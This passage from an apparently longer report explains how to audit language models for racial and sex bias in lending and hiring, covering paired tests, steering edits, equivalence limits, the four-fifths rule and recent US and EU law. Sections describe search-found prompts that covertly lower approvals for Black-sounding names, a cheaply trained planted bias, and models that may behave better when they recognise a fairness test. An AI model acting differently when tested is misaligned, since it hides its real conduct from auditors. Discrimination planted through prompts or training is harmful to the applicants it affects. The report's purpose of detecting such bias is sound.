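A direction from one task usually reduced the effect of race on the other, which is encouraging for transfer. The exception is the fourth row, where a direction made the bias worse on the data it came from. There, the effect of race fell as the push grew to about half the strength shown, then rose as the push grew further. Moving activations to a fixed midpoint avoids this overshoot, whereas a fixed push must be tested again on every task.

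Changing only race gave larger reductions in most cases but tended to lower accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such records can be unrealistic, so the direction captures what makes them unrealistic as well as race. The samples also differed in size and filtering, which confounds the comparison. Anderson and colleagues take no position on whether a medical model should use race, and without a rule about that, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because a bias was removed or because a useful fact was.

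### Making a model steadier against slanted accounts

Hwang and colleagues designed an edit called VALIGN to reduce the decision flips they measured on FRAGILE, their set of retold cases. VALIGN combines an instruction with two changes to the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The instruction asks the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of the text, and to "let your core values guide your judgment". To find a direction for those values, the researchers ask the model what criteria it uses when making decisions, and record its activations. They then find the four directions along which activations change most when a case becomes more vivid or its consequences seem nearer or further away. When the model reads a new case, VALIGN adds the values direction and removes the other four:

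h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here h is the original list of activations, w is the values direction, α is the strength of the push, and v₁ to v₄ are the four directions to remove. The table compares overall flip rates with those from a similar instruction alone.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction only | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
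| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

On Qwen, the instruction alone produced nearly all of the improvement. On Llama, editing the activations added about as much improvement as the instruction had, and VALIGN also worked when two kinds of slanted retelling appeared in the same case. Llama's flip rate after the edit was below the 18% to 23% that ordinary paraphrases had caused in the unedited model, so VALIGN may make Llama less responsive to wording in general. Rerunning the paraphrases and some positive controls on the edited model would show whether it still responds to facts.

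Hwang and colleagues also report that telling the models to evaluate the case objectively raised flip rates to between 51% and 53%. Two unrelated coin tosses would differ about 50% of the time, so it is hard to believe that this instruction made the models so erratic. The researchers note that such prompts also change a model's answers to the original cases. If they measured flips against answers given without the instruction, the flip rate would include that change.

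Removing the model's sensitivity to time could be dangerous in triage, and the accuracy figures do not rule this out. On triage cases, VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 points compared with the slanted versions without it, but only to between 46% and 54%, when guessing between two patients would be right about half the time.

In cases about conflicting duties, the effect on accuracy depended on the model. Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points, while Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points across the three kinds of retelling. Mistral's accuracy fell 18.8 points to 42.1% when the retelling emphasised a particular value, even though its flip rate for that kind of retelling fell from 36.3% to 31.5%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards its own values may conflict with the norms it is meant to apply in the task. Lenders have the same reason for caution, because they want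 a model to apply their credit policy regardless of the values it reports.

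## What a passed test shows, and where to set the pass mark

A model passes a paired test when changing a name or a phrase rarely changes its decisions. It can still make useless decisions, select one group far less often than another, or misjudge the risk of lending to women. The pass covers only the model version, instructions and edits that the tester used. Testers therefore need other measurements too. They also need to choose limits for the directional gap and the flip rate before seeing any results.

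### A model that gives everyone the same answer

A lender's model that declines every application has a flip rate of zero for names, writing styles and gain or loss wording, and a directional gap of zero. No useful model could score better on a paired test. This property is called *trivial invariance*, and a model that approves every application has it too.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave invented mortgage applications to two versions of Google's Gemma-3-12B. The version not yet trained to follow instructions approved every application, whatever the credit score. The model had to answer "A" for approval or "B" for denial, and they suspect it chose "A" because that letter is more common in its training text.

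Overall accuracy can be high even when a model doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. In the loan file from the start of the report, 92 of every 100 borrowers with the applicant's profile repaid in full, so a model that approves all of them is right 92% of the time. A tester should instead report two figures: the share of good borrowers the model approves and the share of bad borrowers it declines. A model that approves everyone scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one that declines everyone scores the reverse. Lenders only see repayment outcomes for loans they make, so they may need experienced loan officers to judge the files of declined applicants.

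A tester can use positive controls to catch trivial invariance, even without repayment records. For example, the tester could require that adding three missed payments lowers the approval rate by at least 20 percentage points. The instruction-trained version of Gemma would probably meet such a requirement, because it approved more applications as credit scores rose.

A model can also respond to the facts and still be consistently wrong about some cases. Race had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, but in 15 of 16 versions of one asthma case, it wrongly told the patient to wait for an appointment.

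### Equal treatment and unequal selection

Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million real job applications handled by pymetrics, which screens applicants for employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played short online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

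These models used only the game results, so a paired test that changed applicants' names would have found a flip rate of zero.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, above the 80% level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected adverse impact. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately and corrected for testing hundreds of them, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more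 from Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants apply for each kind of job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 | 500 | 1.4 |
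| Finance | 300 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The combined figures look perfectly equal, although Black applicants for the finance job succeed at only 60% of the White rate.

Sharing one vendor also linked the decisions of different employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions would have produced. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues also simulated people applying more widely, and found that applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Framing invariance would not help these applicants, because if a perfectly consistent model wrongly rejects someone, every employer that uses it in the same way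 will make the same mistake.

The pymetrics models were conventional classifiers trained on game results, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate adverse impact from a language model. But the arithmetic of combining positions applies to any screening system, as does the finding that a system can select groups at different rates even when its input contains no identity cue. The linked rejections may also occur with language models, since many products rely on the same few, but Bommasani and colleagues did not test any.

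Adverse impact does not prove that the recommendations were wrong either. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict how well people do the job, and only 40% of applicants stated their race.

### When ignoring race and sex makes predictions less accurate

In a calibrated risk model, about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% default on their loans. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical loan files, and 12 of the men and 8 of the women default. A model that ignores sex must give all 200 people the same risk, 10%. It passes every name swap, but it overcharges the women and undercharges the men. A model that uses sex can correctly predict 12% for the men and 8% for the women, but it fails the swap because changing "Mr" to "Ms" changes the price.

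*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in 79,251 three-year personal loans made through a US online platform in 2019. The platform's automated system did not use race or sex. The lender earned an annual return of 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

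A lender that priced risk accurately would earn similar returns on each group, or slightly more on riskier groups if it wanted compensation for the risk. This lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men. But it earned less on both groups, so its targets cannot explain the gap.

The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information. The model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected both errors. Overall predictive performance rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a tester who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. With the corrected model, approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and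 rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points.

The reconstructed model may differ from the lender's. The platform also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. But at any interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers and women less often than men, which suggests that the lender's own scores had the same errors.

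This does not mean that a lender should use race. US law forbids it, and the change would take loans from Black applicants for reasons they may not control. For example, Coots and colleagues suggest that people with similar finances may differ in whether friends or family can help them through a difficult month. Silva's business owner with prejudiced customers raises the same dispute. A paired test measures whether a model ignores the applicant's group, but checking the accuracy of its predictions for each group requires repayment records, whether the model reads tables or letters.

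### A fair output and a biased interior

Tripathy and Buckmann's main experiment used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The instruction-trained Gemma approved 27.3% of the applications with White-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. In 12 pairs it approved only the application with the White-sounding name, and in 10 only the one with the Black-sounding name, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

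They then compared the model's activations for the two versions of each pair. The average difference grew from layer to layer, then fell almost to zero at the last one. At its largest, it was only about 1% of the size of the activations.

Researchers tested whether this difference could affect decisions by multiplying it and adding it to the activations while the model processed applications it had approved under White-sounding names. At some middle layers, adding 40 times the average difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals into denials. Subtracting it for denied applications with Black-sounding names turned far fewer denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the interventions instead worked best on applications with Black-sounding names. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made the answers incoherent.

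The experiment shows that information linked to race reaches layers where it could change a decision, but not that it changes decisions in ordinary use, when it isn't multiplied by 40. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the pushes with differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A control with pushes of equal size would be more convincing.

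Their test of instructions has clearer practical consequences. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-sounding names without openly asking for discrimination. The table shows approval rates under the best instructions from each of four searches, measured on 500 new pairs.

| Search | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
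| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The first two sets of instructions told the model to take the applicant's name into account, so their large gaps are not surprising. The other two did not mention names. The third, which a lender might write in good faith, told the model to favour applicants whose careers and neighbourhoods resembled those of the institution's most reliable past customers. Under those instructions, the model approved applicants with Black-sounding names half as often as those with White-sounding names.

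Tripathy and Buckmann also created a strong bias in a 12-billion-parameter model by training 5,888 added parameters, which cost less than a dollar in computing. They recommend that regulators require tests of a model's internals as well as its outputs. Testing the internals could show a lender that a model is fragile, but to learn how its system treats applicants today, the lender still has to test the outputs using its own instructions. A test of yes-or-no decisions also doesn't cover anything else the system writes, such as a letter explaining the decision.

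### When a model recognises the test

A model could also pass by recognising a fairness test and behaving better than it would in use. There is little direct evidence of this in hiring and lending. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested usually recognised an obvious test, but that doesn't show that they changed their decisions because of it. They rarely recognised the disguised rankings as a test, and those rankings still showed no significant racial gap. This is some evidence that recognising a test did not change these models' decisions, but the study was small and could have missed a small change.

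Karvonen and Marks's results are more worrying, because gaps appeared in several models once the hiring prompt included realistic details. A realistic prompt looks less like a test, but it also gives the model more information to react to, and some versions of the prompt set a stricter standard for acceptance. Any of these differences could have produced the gaps.

A tester can separate these explanations by running the same pairs with two variants of the deployed prompt. One adds a sentence stating that the files belong to a fairness audit, and the other adds a sentence of similar length stating that they arrived that morning. If the gap is smaller with the first sentence, the model is probably reacting to the test. For the main test, it is safer to send each version of a case separately, formatted like a real application and mixed with real files.

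### Limits for the gap and the flip rate

A pass mark needs two limits, one on the directional gap, which measures harm to a group, and one on the flip rate, which measures instability for individuals. "No significant difference" is a poor pass mark for the gap, since a company could pass by running a very small test.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester names the largest acceptable gap in advance, and the model passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies within the limit. This gives a model whose true gap is exactly at the limit at most about a 5% chance of passing. As before, b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction and N is the number of pairs:

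standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

interval = gap ± 1.645 × standard error

For the mortgage test, b is 12, c is 10 and N is 1,500. The gap is 0.13 percentage points and the standard error is 0.31 points, so the interval runs from −0.38 to +0.65. Gemma passes if the limit is 1 point but fails if it is half a point, because 1,500 pairs are too few to rule out a gap slightly larger than half a point.

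The next table applies the same formula to three of Gao and colleagues' hiring results and to an invented test with 100 pairs. Positive gaps favour White-sounding names.

| Test | Flip rate | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Significant gap? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, mortgages | 1.5% | +0.13 | −0.38 to +0.65 | No | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B, hiring | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.83 to −0.51 | Yes | Yes |
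| GPT-oss-120b, hiring | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.52 to +0.20 | No | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, hiring | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.87 to +2.38 | Yes | No |
| Invented small test | 5.0% | +1.00 | −2.7 to +4.7 | No | No |

Gemma-4-31B has a real gap in favour of Black-sounding names, but the data show that it is smaller than 1 point. The invented test found no significant gap but fails because the true gap could be more than 4 points. GPT-oss-120b passes the limit on the gap, but changing the name changed its decision in more than one pair in nine. The second limit, on the flip rate, is necessary to catch this, and GPT-oss-120b would fail any such limit below 11%.

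The formula treats pairs as independent, so a tester who makes many pairs from a few base files should use a cluster bootstrap instead.

Equivalence tests need many pairs. If the true gap is zero, the number required for an 80% chance of passing is about 8.6 × f / L², where f is the flip rate and L is the limit. With a flip rate of 6%, a limit of 1 point requires about 5,100 pairs, and a limit of half a point requires about 20,600. A developer who reduces the flip rate therefore also needs fewer pairs to show that the gap is small.

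No formula can choose the limit. One way to judge it is to count the people it would affect. If 50,000 Black applicants apply to a lender each year, a gap of 1 percentage point means 500 fewer loans for them. The overall approval rate matters too, because losing 1 point means about 4% fewer approvals at a lender that approves 27% of applicants, but a third fewer at one that approves 3%. It therefore makes sense to limit the relative loss as well.

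Priest used both kinds of limit for the consumer complaints, requiring a gap below 1 percentage point and a ratio between the groups' success rates above 0.80. Priest chose these limits after seeing the main results, and so treats them only as a guide to the size of the gaps. A company that wants to call its result a pass has to write down its limits before seeing the results.

The flip-rate limit also has to allow for chance. Gemma flipped on 22 of 1,500 mortgage pairs, or 1.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1%, so it would pass a limit of 3% but not one of 2%. A tester should set a separate limit for borderline files, where most flips occur, and compare the flip rate with the paraphrase baseline. If a name swap and a paraphrase both flip 12% of decisions, the name may have no special effect, but the model is still too unstable for a lender whose limit is 3%.

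### The four-fifths rule

Many companies already have a different pass mark, the *four-fifths rule*. US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In the version Bommasani and colleagues used, a ratio below 0.8 counts only if the difference is also statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule is meant for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ, so it is too lenient for a paired test, in which the qualifications are identical. If an employer invited 50% of applicants under White-sounding names and 41% of the same applicants under Black-sounding names, the ratio would be 0.82 and the employer would pass, even though the names alone reduced invitations by nearly a fifth.

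The ratio also depends heavily on the share of applicants who succeed. GPT-3.5-turbo and the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment both had a gap of about 2.1 percentage points. The model invited about nine in ten applicants, so its ratio was 0.98. The employers contacted about a quarter, so theirs was about 0.92. If an employer invited only 5% of White applicants, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.58.

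Critics also object to using the ratio on real outcomes. Coots and colleagues point out that a low ratio in lending may reflect differences in creditworthiness, so it cannot establish discrimination. A high ratio doesn't guarantee fairness either, because combining results from different positions can hide large gaps. Priest notes that the rule itself allows smaller differences to count as adverse impact. The ratio is best used as a reason to investigate a particular position, alongside a paired test with much stricter limits.

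### Testing again after an update

A pass applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The race gap in OpenAI's models changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and was no longer detectable in GPT-5.4-mini. An employer that added points for Black applicants to correct GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would have made the bias worse by keeping that correction with GPT-4o-mini.

A company should also retest after changing the instructions, the cut-off, the file format or the answer options. If the provider allows it, the company should fix the exact model version it uses, so that the model isn't updated without its knowledge. It can reuse one set of pairs to compare versions, but it should add new pairs each time in case developers have tuned the system to the old ones.

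The company should also run its unedited files through both the old and new versions. Suppose both versions have a gap of zero and a flip rate of 2%, but they disagree about 9% of applicants. Each version passes on its own, yet the outcome for those applicants depends on whether they are assessed before or after the update. Positive controls and a review by experienced staff can show whether the new decisions are better.

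### What the law asks

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The table compares what a paired test measures with these two kinds of discrimination and three newer laws.

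| Law | Main question or duty | What a paired test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment in US employment and credit | Did a protected characteristic influence the decision? | Direct evidence of whether a cue for that characteristic changed it |
| Disparate impact | Does a neutral practice disadvantage a group without good reason? | Very little, because the answer depends on real applicants |
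| New York City's Local Law 144 | Have an auditor compare groups' selection rates | Extra evidence, but not the required ratios |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Part of the evidence of care |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Find and reduce bias, and keep monitoring the system | Evidence about bias and stability |

Disparate treatment is illegal whichever group it favours, so a limit on the gap must apply in both directions. This is particularly important because recent models have more often favoured women and Black applicants. Adding race to a risk model to correct it, as in Coots and colleagues' example, would also be disparate treatment.

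The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal employment discrimination law. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial discrimination. The opinion does not change Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC now prioritizes disparate treatment, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains.

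The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued the rule, so employers need to check whether it has since. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Stopping such testing would be risky because rejected applicants can still sue.

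Credit law has moved the same way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The regulation had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the consumer law group NCLC, which opposes the change. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which courts have interpreted as covering disparate impact.

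New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor combined data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can hide adverse impact in individual positions. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

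Colorado's law was due to apply from February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. Companies should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

The EU AI Act treats systems for recruitment, personal credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the date when duties for such systems begin, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for these uses. Companies therefore need to confirm which date applies. The Act sets no maximum flip rate or gap, which leaves companies to justify their own limits.

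The Workday lawsuit involves both kinds of question. Gao and colleagues describe it as the first case of its kind to broadly target algorithmic hiring decisions. A paired test of the software, set up as a particular employer used it, could show whether a name or graduation year changed a recommendation. To learn whether the software rejected a larger share of older applicants, the parties would need records of real applications for each position.
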